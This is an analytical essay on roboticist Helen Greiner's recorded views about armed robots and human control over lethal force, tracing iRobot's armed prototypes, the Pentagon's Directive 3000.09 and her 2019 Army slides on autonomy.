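# Helen Greiner's views on autonomy, human control and lethal autonomous weapons

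## Greiner's career and the meaning of human control over a weapon

Helen Greiner is a roboticist and entrepreneur who co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a portable tracked robot that American soldiers used in Afghanistan and Iraq for scouting and bomb disposal. She later founded a drone maker, CyPhy Works, and then advised the US Army on robotics and artificial intelligence. Her career coincided with a long debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a further human decision. Her statements on lethal force are few, and the most direct are available only as reporters' paraphrases. Interpreting them therefore depends heavily on what "autonomous" and "human control" mean, since someone can want a robot to do nearly everything alone and still want a person to decide when it fires.

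### From iRobot to the Army

Greiner founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle and Rodney Brooks. According to *Helen Greiner*, a biography that the National Defense Industrial Association carried for its 2019 robotics conference, she was president until 2004 and chairman until 2008, and her tenure led to the deployment of 6,000 PackBots with US forces. iRobot's announcements up to 2008 about its armed prototypes therefore came from a company she helped to lead, but they are weaker evidence of her opinion than her own words.

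The Charles River Museum's short profile, *Helen Greiner*, names her as the founder of CyPhy Works, whose drones included the Pocket Flyer and the PARC (Persistent Aerial Reconnaissance and Communications). By 2019 she had moved to the Army as a "highly qualified expert", a type of appointment that brings outside specialists into the Defense Department. She worked on robotics, autonomous systems and AI in the office that runs Army acquisition, and she gave a keynote on autonomy while in that position. According to NDIA's biography, she was advising the Army "as of 2018". Neither biography records when the appointment ended or what she has done since.

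### Autonomy belongs to functions

Military definitions tie a robot's autonomy to particular tasks, while everyday speech treats a robot as either autonomous or not. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2018) takes its definitions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A robot is a powered machine that acts under direct human control, computer control or both. Autonomy is the independence that people grant a system "to execute a given task", so they can grant it for one task and withhold it for the next on the same machine.

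A soldier can have sole control of a tracked robot's gun even if the robot does other things without help, such as righting itself after a fall, planning a path around a wall, driving back toward its operator when the radio link drops, and keeping its camera on a moving car. The gun is a payload, the general term for equipment fitted to a robot for a task, such as a camera or a gripper. Adding a gun makes the robot a weapon, but not necessarily an autonomous one, because a person may still be choosing every target from a distance.

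Fielded and experimental machines show the same mixture of autonomous and human-controlled functions. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, describes Russia's Marker, a ground combat robot that navigates by itself and uses machine vision to follow targets but needs a person's authorization to use lethal force. Commentators do not always distinguish between these functions. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a legal commentary from July 2026, introduces the US Marine Corps' Bullfrog gun system as an example of fielded autonomous weapons. It describes the system as automatically detecting, tracking and aiming at drones, but omits who selects the target and who fires, which would determine whether the system is an autonomous weapon.

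*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the Pentagon's definition depends on the human's role in targeting, regardless of the hardware. It says the definition should cover command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. On that view, a simple drone that cannot pick a target could still be the final component of an autonomous weapon system if software elsewhere picked the target and no person reviewed the choice.

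### One armed robot, with a person in, on and out of the loop

Suppose a small tracked robot guards the approach to a supply depot at night. It has a camera, a machine gun and a radio link to one soldier. Under remote operation, the soldier does all the work of watching the video, noticing a figure by the fence, identifying a rifle, choosing the figure as a target, aiming and firing. Engineers then add software that can detect people, recognize weapons and keep the gun on a moving target. This lets them divide the work between the soldier and the software in several ways, which people usually describe by the soldier's position relative to a decision "loop".

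| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Software flags movement; the soldier watches too | Software flags movement; the soldier can watch | Software flags movement |
| Identifying | Software suggests "armed person"; the soldier checks | Software applies the label; the soldier can check it | Software applies the label |
| Choosing | The soldier decides whether to attack this figure | Software selects the figure; the soldier can reject it | Software selects the figure |
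| Firing | The gun fires only on the soldier's command | The gun fires unless the soldier stops it | The gun fires and nobody can step in |

The robot could drive the same way in all three columns, and find and identify targets in nearly the same way. The columns differ in who chooses the target and in what happens if the soldier does nothing. In that case, the robot doesn't fire if a person is in the loop, but it does if a person is on the loop.

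The labels describe how a machine is used, so one machine can move between them. Al Qubaisi's example of a human on the loop is South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, which can identify, track and verbally challenge intruders in the demilitarized zone, and can fire without human input. But Al Qubaisi also notes that current deployments reportedly require a person's authorization first, which under the same definitions puts the human in the loop. The out-of-the-loop example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that flies to an area, searches for enemy radar and dives on what it finds. A person still decides to launch it and chooses where, but human control ends at launch, and nobody approves the particular radar it attacks.

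A lost radio signal can also move a weapon from one category to another. If the depot robot needs the soldier's command to fire, it can't fire once the link breaks. But if it fires unless the soldier stops it, no one can stop it after the link breaks, and it keeps shooting with the human out of the loop unless its designers made it hold fire when it loses the signal.

None of these labels measures how good the human decision is. A soldier with two seconds, a grainy picture and a high-confidence identification on the screen may approve whatever the software suggests and still count as in the loop. Many supporters of a treaty on these weapons therefore ask for "meaningful human control", a standard under which a person has enough information, time and authority to make a real decision about each use of force. On-the-loop supervision varies just as much. The legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund,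 whose survey of the debate JURIST summarizes, found proposals ranging from a power to cancel or suspend an attack, through "sufficient time for deliberation", to direct control "at all times".

"The soldier" is also a simplification. CSIS reports that a single first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine typically involves three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the call to attack. Saying that "a human decides" does not specify which of them decides, or on what information.

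### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military's rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an internal policy that binds the Department but is not a statute. The 2012 version took effect four years after Greiner left her post as chair of iRobot and, with administrative changes from 2017, was in force when she joined the Army. The 2023 version replaced it in January of that year.

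Both versions use the same sentence to require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate" in its glossary or contains the phrase "in the loop". The 2023 version requires senior officials to check that a design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". That wording seems to let judgment come early, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use a weapon, as well as at the moment of firing.

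The definitions distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a person on the loop, which the 2023 text calls operator-supervised, and weapons with a person out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot.

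So the directive does not require a human to approve every shot, even from semi-autonomous weapons. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", to use the glossary's example, and the weapon may then engage the tanks in it. The operator may not select a type of tank and leave the weapon to look for examples, because a general class does not count as a specific group.

Applied to the depot robot, the 2023 rules sort its possible versions like this:

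- An unarmed version falls outside the directive altogether, however independently it drives. A PackBot that carries only a camera could be fully autonomous without engaging this policy.
- An armed version for which the soldier selects each target goes through ordinary acquisition and legal review. It escapes the extra senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to select targets itself.
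- A supervised version that shoots down incoming drones to protect the people at the depot also escapes senior review, because its targets are objects and the attack leaves little time.
- A supervised version that selects people needs senior approval, and so does any version that applies lethal force with the human out of the loop.

Engineers who add software that lets a remotely operated gun select its own human targets would also need that approval, because the directive treats the modified gun as a new autonomous weapon.

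Senior officials review the weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the first time. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for more input. They also examine risks to people and objects that are not targets, test results, operator training and legality. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still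 requires the military services to conduct legal reviews.

Other changes between the versions directly affect armed robots. In 2012 the department required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to prevent them from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if communications were lost or degraded. The 2023 text omits that sentence. Much of its effect probably survives, because a robot built to start choosing targets when its radio failed would have an autonomous mode and so would generally need senior approval. But senior officials could now approve a design that the 2012 rule prohibited. The revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects, so a supervised weapon that protects a robot from an attacking drone no longer needs senior review.

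Observers on different sides agreed that the overall approach changed little. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch judged the directive an inadequate response to the dangers and found that it "revises, but does not radically change" the earlier policy. A defense official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with additions including a flowchart and a new working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

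People nonetheless keep reading the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026) that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it defines an autonomous weapon as a system that needs no further operator input after activation. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, described it more accurately when he told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. It does make some weapons harder to approve.

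The directive's status is less clear as of December 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon AI memorandum from January had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. But the directive was still in force on June 5, when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee had added a framework stressing human judgment to its version of the annual defense bill, while largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons.

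The 90 days ended in early September. On September 23, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's senior review as a current requirement and mentioned no new version. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest text that can be quoted with confidence. It is also the best guess at what is in force in December 2026, though the Pentagon may have signed a successor during the autumn.

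## The rule she stated while her companies' robots were being armed, 2002 to 2018

American soldiers first took the PackBot into combat in Afghanistan in 2002, ten years before the Pentagon had a directive on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Companies Ready Army of Robots for Iraq*, published in The Moscow Times shortly before the 2003 invasion, describes how soldiers had searched caves without it. An infantryman crawled in with a rope around his waist, throwing a grappling hook ahead of him to probe for mines and booby traps. The Pentagon asked iRobot to adapt its prototypes, and six weeks later PackBots were driving into a cave complex near the Pakistani border and sending video back to the troops.

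Greiner told Durant (2003), who profiled her for Technology Review, that the soldiers had been skeptical. They knew how to clear caves and saw no need for robots. But when they stood at the mouth of a dark cave last occupied by an enemy fighter, "they started calling for the robots." Colonel Bruce Jette, who accompanied the robots for the Army, remembered a warmer welcome. In the report that The Moscow Times carried, he said the soldiers' first reaction was "Where have you been?"

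In Iraq the PackBot's main job became disposing of roadside bombs, and Greiner's argument for it stayed the same. In Engadget's *Helen Greiner, Chairman and Cofounder of iRobot* (2004), she said of PackBot number 129, which had come back to the company after a bomb blew it up that April, "better a robot than a soldier." She told Knowledge at Wharton in 2006 that the military used to send soldiers in bomb suits and now sent her robots. That June she spoke at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. *Robotic technology lowers military risks* (United Press International, 2006) quoted her as saying that the answer to suicide bombers was to do things remotely: "You're making a decision to put a robot at risk."

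*What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* (Lester, 2018), an Atlantic article that Defense One republished, gives some evidence of how many people the robots spared. A Defense Department employee who received the Navy's blown-up robots counted more than 260 between 1997 and 2012, and reckoned that each meant at least one fewer human casualty. Ellen Purdy, who led the department's joint ground robotics office during the wars, put the figure for all the services in the thousands. Both were judging a program they had worked on, and neither figure is a controlled estimate, but each robot destroyed by a bomb took a blast that might have hit a technician.

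These robots were remotely operated. An Air Force bomb technician told Lester that she watched the PackBot's video through an eyepiece and steered with something very like a PlayStation controller. Greiner told Engadget that the robot was a "versatile payload carrier", and iRobot had added cameras, chemical sensors and bomb-disposal equipment to it. *Robots Clean Floors—and Save Lives, Panel Says* (Rash, 2006) quoted her at the Heritage event: "As the threat changes, we change the payload." She was talking about tactical uses in general and did not mention guns. But neither the argument from soldiers' safety nor the modular design gives a reason to exclude weapons, so any limit on them would need a different basis.

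### The 2005 statement

In a 2005 Associated Press profile, the reporter wrote that Greiner "has said" robots should not have the power to "decide on their own" whether to kill a person. This paraphrase is the earliest direct evidence of her position. The reporter had interviewed her for the piece, but "has said" leaves unclear when she said it and to whom.

The paraphrase concerns who decides, so it is much weaker than Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots should not harm humans, which the AP set beside it. iRobot took its name from Asimov's stories. A robot that fires when a soldier presses a button breaks Asimov's rule but not Greiner's. Her rule clearly excludes a gun that attacks people with the human out of the loop. It probably also excludes one with a human on the loop, since the machine still makes the choice, but someone could argue that supervised machines are not acting "on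 their own."

The position required no change to iRobot's military robots at the time because, according to the AP, humans directly controlled all of them and none carried a weapon. Greiner stressed the PackBot's "defensive role" (the reporter's phrase). But the company was already developing the robot's ability to carry payloads, possibly including weapons, and the reporter expected the industry's work to lead to armed robots that did the shooting themselves. John Pike, a defense analyst, predicted highly effective robot killers on the battlefield by the end of the following decade.

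### Guns as payloads

Joe Dyer, a retired vice admiral who ran iRobot's military division, explained the company's policy to Military & Aerospace Electronics in an interview from about the same time. He said iRobot did not build armed robots but would deliver a weapons payload for the PackBot if the military asked for one to protect soldiers. The company would also "continue to put humans in the decision-making process." Dyer's wording is looser than Greiner's, because a human can take part in a decision-making process without making the final decision to fire.

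That October iRobot showed a PackBot that could locate snipers, a joint project with Boston University. HeraldNet's *Robot maker now has a new target* (2005) reported that in firing-range tests the system found the source of gunfire from over 100 meters away 94 percent of the time. The report called the robot solely defensive but noted that the technology could lead others to build robots that fire. In *Wired for War* (2009), the defense analyst P. W. Singer described the same system in more aggressive terms, writing that it instantly targeted the sniper with an infrared laser. That year his essay *In the Loop?* quoted an American officer who thought that a machine able to put a laser on a target automatically could just as well "hit it with a bullet."

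Soldiers sometimes armed robots themselves without waiting for manufacturers. Lester reports that in the mid-2000s a group of soldiers in Iraq taped a Claymore mine to a small surveillance robot, sent it down an alley and killed a man. The robot was another company's, but the case shows how little engineering it takes to turn a remotely operated scout into a remotely operated weapon.

By October 2006 iRobot had armed robots of its own, and Greiner was showing them to reporters at the Army association's annual exhibition in Washington. *War Robots Invade Washington* (Rash, 2006) describes one with a pair of swiveling 12-gauge shotguns and a larger diesel-powered one with a .30-caliber machine gun. The report is a poor guide to who controlled them, because Rash called the exhibits "autonomous killing machines" but then described the shotguns as "remotely controlled" and the machine gun as "set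 up for totally automated operation." He paraphrased Greiner rather than quoting her, and only in her reply to a joke. When he asked whether she could send the shotgun robot out to get ducks for dinner, she said that it probably could bag one or two but that its real purpose was more serious.

Some of the confusion may come from firearms vocabulary. A fully automatic gun keeps firing while somebody holds the trigger, and an autoloading gun chambers its own next round, but neither property determines who chooses the target.

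Nextgov's *PackBot gets a promotion*, a report on the same exhibition, quotes Greiner on the larger robot, the Warrior, a new model that could carry weapons, reconnaissance equipment or a wounded soldier. She said that the Warrior, "with its capabilities and some autonomy," might begin to "act like a member of the squad." She probably meant that it could help with the squad's work, since when she used the same image with Roosevelt, in *iRobot's New Multimission Warrior*, she was explaining that the robot could relieve soldiers of burdens such as their packs. A literal reading would be hard to reconcile with her 2005 statement, because a human squad member carries a rifle and decides when to fire it. Nextgov listed the semiautonomous functions of iRobot's battlefield robots as navigation, mapping and "perimeter operations." The first two concern movement. The third could mean patrolling a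 perimeter or defending it, and the report doesn't specify which.

Greiner also talked about swarms as a way to search. She told Knowledge at Wharton about 128 research robots, each smaller than a Roomba, that searched for orange cones and told one another when they needed a teammate with a particular sensor. For military use, she imagined a team of PackBots searching a building faster than one could. Nextgov's reporter, rather than Greiner, wrote that swarming would someday let robots work together "independent of human direction." When she praised autonomy in her own words during these years, the robots were moving, searching or carrying.

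The next weapon was a stun device. In June 2007 iRobot announced an alliance with TASER International, in a statement reproduced by SecurityInfoWatch as *iRobot and TASER Deliver New Robot Capabilities for Defense* (2007). The companies had built a working PackBot Explorer fitted with the device and planned robots that could "remotely engage, incapacitate and control dangerous suspects" for police and soldiers. "Remotely" suggests a person at the controls, although the announcement doesn't specify who would fire. It quotes Dyer and not Greiner, so it is evidence of what the company she chaired was willing to sell, but not of her own views.

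Greiner spoke most clearly about arming a robot that year, when discussing a heavier version of the Warrior. Army Technology reported that iRobot was building it to handle a machine gun, 40mm explosive rounds or a multi-barrel gun, made by the Australian company Metal Storm, that fired 16 rounds a second. Greiner called the robot a "multimission platform." "It can be deploying weapons systems," she said, before listing resupply, perimeter security and clearing buildings. She presented weapons as the first of the product's uses, rather than merely tolerating them as something customers might add later.

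Lester calls the Metal Storm version "semi-autonomous", while Melanson, in *Metal Storm demos FireStorm firearm-equipped iRobot bot*, calls the gun on a Warrior "remotely-operated." Both can be right if the robot did some of its own driving and a person fired the gun. Lester says nobody used the armed robot in the field.

iRobot had therefore gone from no armed robots in 2005 to several armed prototypes by the end of 2007. Since none of these accounts establishes that any of them chose its own human targets, they don't show Greiner breaking the rule that the AP reported. They do show that the rule was never an objection to building armed robots.

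### How firm was "in the loop"?

Singer's *In the Loop?* is the best contemporary challenge to positions like Greiner's, though it doesn't mention her. Singer had found that military people and specialists tended either to avoid the question of human control or to insist that a human would always be in the loop. He thought the pressures of combat would produce one exception after another.

One pressure was staffing. The Army's Future Combat Systems program, for which iRobot had a $51.4 million contract to develop a small scouting robot, planned to have two people jointly supervise ten ground robots. The robots would still need permission to fire, but researchers had found that operators' performance fell by half, on average, when they controlled two drones instead of one. A supervisor who can't follow ten robots has a weak basis for letting any of them fire. A second pressure was that an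 enemy could jam the radio link, so officers who disliked autonomous firing still wanted a backup for lost communications. The third was speed, because a sniper can escape in the seconds a person takes to decide.

Singer also argued that a human in the loop may contribute very little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis defense system was in its least autonomous mode, and the crew had data showing that the plane was civilian. But the computer's icon marked it as a probable enemy fighter. None of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged this, and they authorized the shot. Their decision satisfies a rule that humans must decide, and it is hard to see what more Greiner's version of that rule, as the AP reported it, would have required of them.

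Her position was about what robots should be allowed to do, so these arguments don't refute it. Someone can accept Singer's forecast that militaries will drift toward autonomous weapons and still think they shouldn't. But he does undermine the idea that a company can arm robots, promise that people will keep making the decisions, and expect the promise to hold without further effort.

### Drones and the wrong kind of worry

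After Greiner moved to CyPhy Works in 2008, her public comments for several years were mostly about drones and people's fear of them. In November 2014 Gideon Rose, the editor of *Foreign Affairs*, asked her about artificial intelligence and about Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. She said she did not see AI as an existential threat and that nothing she had seen "right at this moment" worried her as a danger to humans. If she did see such a technology, she said, "sure, I'd be worried." She thought such fears meanwhile took attention away from real problems such as global warming, genocide, fundamentalism and biological weapons.

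Rose's questions were about machines that threaten humanity as a whole, so her answers should not be read as her view of autonomous weapons. A gun that picks its own targets can kill the wrong person without any AI turning against its makers. But she also described AI in the interview as "totally a machine" and "an algorithm", and rejected comparisons with a brain. That view is an obvious reason not to let such a machine decide who dies, though she did not draw that conclusion in the interview.

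Rose also asked how people would stay safe once anyone could buy a drone. Greiner answered that a terrorist could already get one from a hobby store and pack it with explosives, and that only human intelligence work was likely to catch the plot. She compared drones with cars, which people still sell even though suicide attackers use them. She saw the person planning the attack as the danger, and finding that person as the remedy. This reasoning fits a drone that somebody steers into a crowd better than it fits a weapon that selects its own targets, which could kill people nobody had planned to kill.

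Her other statements from this period were promotional. At a TEDx event in Boston in 2015, Lester writes, she remarked that people seemed more worried about flying robots than other kinds and said, "I'd like to change this conversation." She imagined a drone that could spot an abandoned knapsack in a crowd and carry it off. Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone interviewed her that July and wrote in Robohub's *The Drone Center's Weekly Roundup* (2015) that she believed drones would be "a force for good." The center's summary doesn't address lethal force.

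Greiner's hopes for CyPhy's PARC drone involved a great deal of autonomy, but only for surveillance. The drone could stay up for weeks, and the US military used it to watch over dangerous checkpoints. According to Lester, Greiner hoped for thousands of them around the world that would eventually operate independently. Lester adds that they could replace human monitors.

### Deciding to kill and being ordered to kill

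Lester's April 2018 article contains the fullest account of Greiner's position. It opens with a case from July 2016, when Dallas police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a Northrop Grumman bomb-disposal robot, drove it toward a gunman barricaded in a college building, and killed him. Lester uses the case to ask what happens when machines built to save lives become weapons.

In Lester's paraphrase, Greiner was "quick to insist" that a weaponized robot was "fair game" provided that a human pulled the trigger, "even remotely." This is more specific than the AP's 2005 report of what robots should not do, because it gives a condition under which arming them is acceptable. The condition covers every remotely operated gun, since a person who pulls the trigger for each shot is in the loop. Taken strictly, it doesn't cover a gun that a soldier only supervises, or a semi-autonomous weapon that times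 its own shots at targets an operator has chosen. Nobody seems to have asked her about either, and the literal wording of a paraphrase is weak evidence of her view.

Lester then describes a "critical ethical distinction" between a robot that decides to kill somebody and a robot that somebody orders to kill. In the second case the robot is an instrument, however far away its operator is, and the decision belongs to the person at the trigger. The reason given is that there is something dehumanizing about a machine deciding who lives and who dies. Lester attributes both the distinction and the reason jointly to "Greiner, Purdy, and the DOD", but quotes none of them on dehumanization. Greiner probably accepted the distinction, which matches what the AP had reported 13 years earlier. It is less certain that she would have given that reason in those terms.

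Lester also heard "over and over" that the US military would never use autonomous robots that identify and attack people. That prediction shouldn't be credited to Greiner, since the article quotes Purdy saying this, but not her. The prediction was also doubtful. Lester wrongly describes Directive 3000.09 as a ban on autonomous weapons, and Singer had reported that the Army asked for proposals as early as 2007 for a system capable of "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention."

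Lester's own objection is that armed robots upset the self-defense reasoning behind the rules for killing in war and policing, which rest on the idea that you may kill someone who is trying to kill you. If one side sends a machine that can't die or feel pain, she argues, it is no longer clear when the operator should direct it to kill and when to disarm. This objection applies to the robots that Greiner accepts. A human pulled the trigger in Dallas, so the killing meets Greiner's condition, but one can still ask whether the police had to kill the man when they had only a robot in the hallway. Lester doesn't report what Greiner thought of the case.

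The objection is stronger for policing than for war. Police generally need an imminent threat to justify lethal force, and officers who are out of range have more time to try something else. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters who are not threatening them at that moment, as artillery crews and bomber pilots have long done. But even in war, a soldier who operates a robot from the next street can wait for a surrender that would be too dangerous to wait for in person. Greiner's condition establishes who decides, but not whether the operator must hold fire for longer because he is safe.

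In her answer, she defended weaponized robots that Endeavor Robotics, the company that took over iRobot's military business, had developed after she left. She focused on the soldier, saying that if her own son or daughter were out there, she wouldn't want that child having to "stick their head around the corner and take a shot." This is the article's only direct quotation from her on armed robots.

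This is the argument she had made about caves and roadside bombs, now applied to shooting. It is a good reason to put an armed robot at the corner, but not to require that a human fire its gun. A gun that chose its own targets would protect her son or daughter just as well, and might protect them better if the enemy could jam the radio. The requirement for human control therefore needs a separate justification, which is that machines should not decide who dies. The only recorded reason for that view is the one Lester attributes to the whole group.

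Meanwhile, Endeavor was automating more of what the PackBot could do before anyone fired a weapon. Lester reports that the company had built a version that needed no operator and had run simulations in which the robot entered buildings, mapped them and marked the location of radiation, chemicals and enemy combatants. Even if a soldier took every shot based on such a map, the robot would already have classified people as enemies.

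## Her case for more autonomy as an Army adviser, 2019 onward

Greiner joined the Army in June 2018, two months after Lester's article appeared. On April 24, 2019, she gave a keynote to officers and robot makers in Columbus, Georgia. The program for NDIA's *2019 Robotics Capabilities Conference & Exhibition* (2019) billed it as a talk on how the Army was changing the way it buys equipment, and most of her slides are about that. But in the slide deck, *Military Robot Development*, Greiner also explained why an army should want robots in combat and answered people who doubted it. The deck is her fullest surviving document on military robots, although it consists of speaker's notes, and the phrases that bear on lethal force are only a few words long.

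### Why send a robot at all

Greiner started with the drawbacks of robots. They are more complex than the equipment they replace, so they may be less reliable, and they are harder to service. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can give a robot away because they send out energy that an enemy may detect, while cameras and microphones only receive energy. A robot is also "not as autonomous as a soldier" and has no "common sense". She wrote "So there better be darn good reasons" above her list of benefits.

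She had given several of those reasons in her iRobot years. Robots keep soldiers at a safer distance, stay out on longer missions, and don't need armor or comfortable seats for a crew. But after "riskier missions" she listed four things she had not mentioned in her earlier recorded statements: "Get closer", "Check for non-combatants", "Shoot second" and "Commander sign off". She had always argued that military robots protect soldiers, and here she suggested that they could also protect people whom a frightened soldier might shoot by mistake.

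### What a robot gains by shooting second

Suppose a soldier meets a man in a corridor who is holding something that may be a rifle. Waiting to be sure may get the soldier killed if it is a rifle, but firing immediately kills a civilian if it is a broom handle. The decision depends heavily on who or what is standing in the corridor. Let *p* be the probability that the man is about to attack, *L* the loss if he attacks and nobody stops him, and *H* the harm of killing him if he is innocent. Firing has the lower expected harm only when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*).

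For a soldier who values his own life and the stranger's equally, *L* equals *H*, and he should fire once an attack is more likely than not. If a robot is in the corridor and its loss counts for a hundredth of a life, the threshold rises to about 99 percent. The numbers are invented, and the formula gives no weight to an attacker's life, but the comparison explains Greiner's phrase. A robot can let the other side fire first because its loss matters much less than a person's death. While it waits, it can move to a better angle, its operator can call on the man to put the object down, and someone can show the video to a commander.

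Given the phrases around it, "commander sign off" probably means that a commander approves the shot, although Greiner could have meant that a commander approves the mission beforehand. If she meant the shot, sign-off goes further than the condition Lester reported in 2018, that a human pull the trigger, because it adds a second person with more authority and some time to think. Supporters of meaningful human control ask for much the same thing. But Greiner listed it as a benefit that robots make possible, and she did not recommend in the slides that the Army require it.

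The Army would also have to choose to use the extra time. A commander whose soldiers are out of range could just as easily let the robot shoot first. If the robot is covering a squad, holding fire puts human lives at risk. And an enemy who learns that the robots always shoot second can take an unopposed first shot at each of them.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had started from the same premise a decade earlier in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure of its target because it doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation, and that fear and anger don't affect its judgment. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot the laws of war prohibit. He thought robots with such software might eventually behave better than human soldiers in some narrowly defined situations.

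So the same fact about robots supports opposite arrangements. Arkin would let the machine use the spare time to reach a better decision, while under Greiner's list a commander would use it. Which is better depends largely on whether software can recognize a surrender, a toy gun or a farmer guarding his goats. Greiner's remark about common sense is a reason to doubt that the robots of 2019 could, but that doubt would weaken as machines improved.

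### Missiles have no common sense either

Greiner then addressed four objections to robots in combat. One was that their sensors can be detected, and she replied that passive sensing would mature. Another was that robots lack common sense, to which she replied, "neither do missiles, use appropriately".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a weapon must understand its surroundings before an army may use it, since armies have never held artillery shells to that standard. But a person usually chooses a missile's target. Before launch, a pilot uses common sense to judge that a vehicle is a lawful target, and the missile then only has to reach it. The comparison therefore supports robots that attack targets a soldier has picked, but it gives little support to robots that pick their own.

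The Harpy can find its own targets without common sense because the radars it attacks emit distinctive signals, but nothing comparable identifies an enemy fighter in a crowded street.

The comparison is also weaker for a weapon that stays in place. Most missiles arrive within minutes, before the scene their operator judged has changed much. Greiner counted longer missions among the advantages of robots, but after a robot has stood at a crossroads for six hours, the people around it may not be the ones its commander had in mind.

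Her argument then depends on what "use appropriately" means, which she did not define on the slide. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three practical ways to control such weapons. Designers can restrict the types of target, commanders can restrict where the weapon operates, and a person can supervise it during use. An armed robot subject to all three would be under much tighter control than one whose commander had only restricted where it operates, yet someone could call either use appropriate.

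Finally, she answered people who thought the technology wasn't ready by saying that "the only way to make it ready is to build". She quoted General Rick Lynch's maxim, "If you are not fielding, you are failing", and recommended a cycle of developing and testing a robot, giving it to selected units, then testing, upgrading and buying again.

For driving and scouting this is sensible, because early failures mostly waste money and damage machines. iRobot had learned about caves by sending prototypes into them. The argument is much weaker for software that chooses whom to shoot, since some of its early mistakes would harm bystanders. Greiner did care about safety. She wanted every Army project to move to the second version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of open-source robot software. She quoted the chief executive of Open Robotics, which develops it, as saying that the first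 version couldn't reasonably pass the quality checks that safety-critical products need. But in the slides she doesn't distinguish between functions that the Army can improve in the field and those that must work before deployment.

### An armed robot loses its radio link

Greiner's reply about communications comes closest to addressing the decision to kill. Skeptics had argued that an enemy would disrupt the link between a robot and its operator, and she answered that robots "will be more autonomous".

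She returned to the problem that August at a Washington conference of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, an industry group. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army robotics expert urges industry to get involved with unmanned enabling technologies* (2019), she expected cyberattacks on robots' computers and data links to increase. The article adds that builders must therefore emphasize new kinds of autonomy that help vehicles overcome attacks on their sensors and links. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it does not specify what the vehicle should do by itself.

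In a hypothetical case, a squad sends a tracked robot with a machine gun into a building while its operator watches the video from two streets away. On the second floor, the camera picks up a man holding something long. The software marks him, the turret turns to follow him, and then enemy jamming cuts the link. The table compares what Greiner's 2019 remarks imply for each function with the rule that reporters paraphrased in 2005 and 2018. Both columns are inferences, since she is not on record as discussing such a case.

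| Function after the link fails | Her 2019 remarks | Her earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving out, or to a place with a signal | Favor autonomy | Allows it |
| Continuing to map the building with passive sensors | Favor autonomy | Allows it |
| Marking people and objects of interest | Favor it as an aid to the operator | Allows it |
| Keeping the gun on the man | Favor it as an aid to the operator | Probably allows it |
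| Firing at him, if the operator had already selected him | No position | Unclear |
| Choosing somebody else and firing | No position | Forbids it |

The two paraphrases of Greiner's views suggest different answers on whether a robot that has lost its link may fire at a man the operator had already selected. Her 2005 objection was to robots that decide "on their own" whether to kill, and here a person had decided. Her 2018 condition was that a human pull the trigger, which nobody can do with the link down. Directive 3000.09, as it stood in 2019, ruled out a design that would choose somebody else, but it did not rule out one that would fire at the man already selected.

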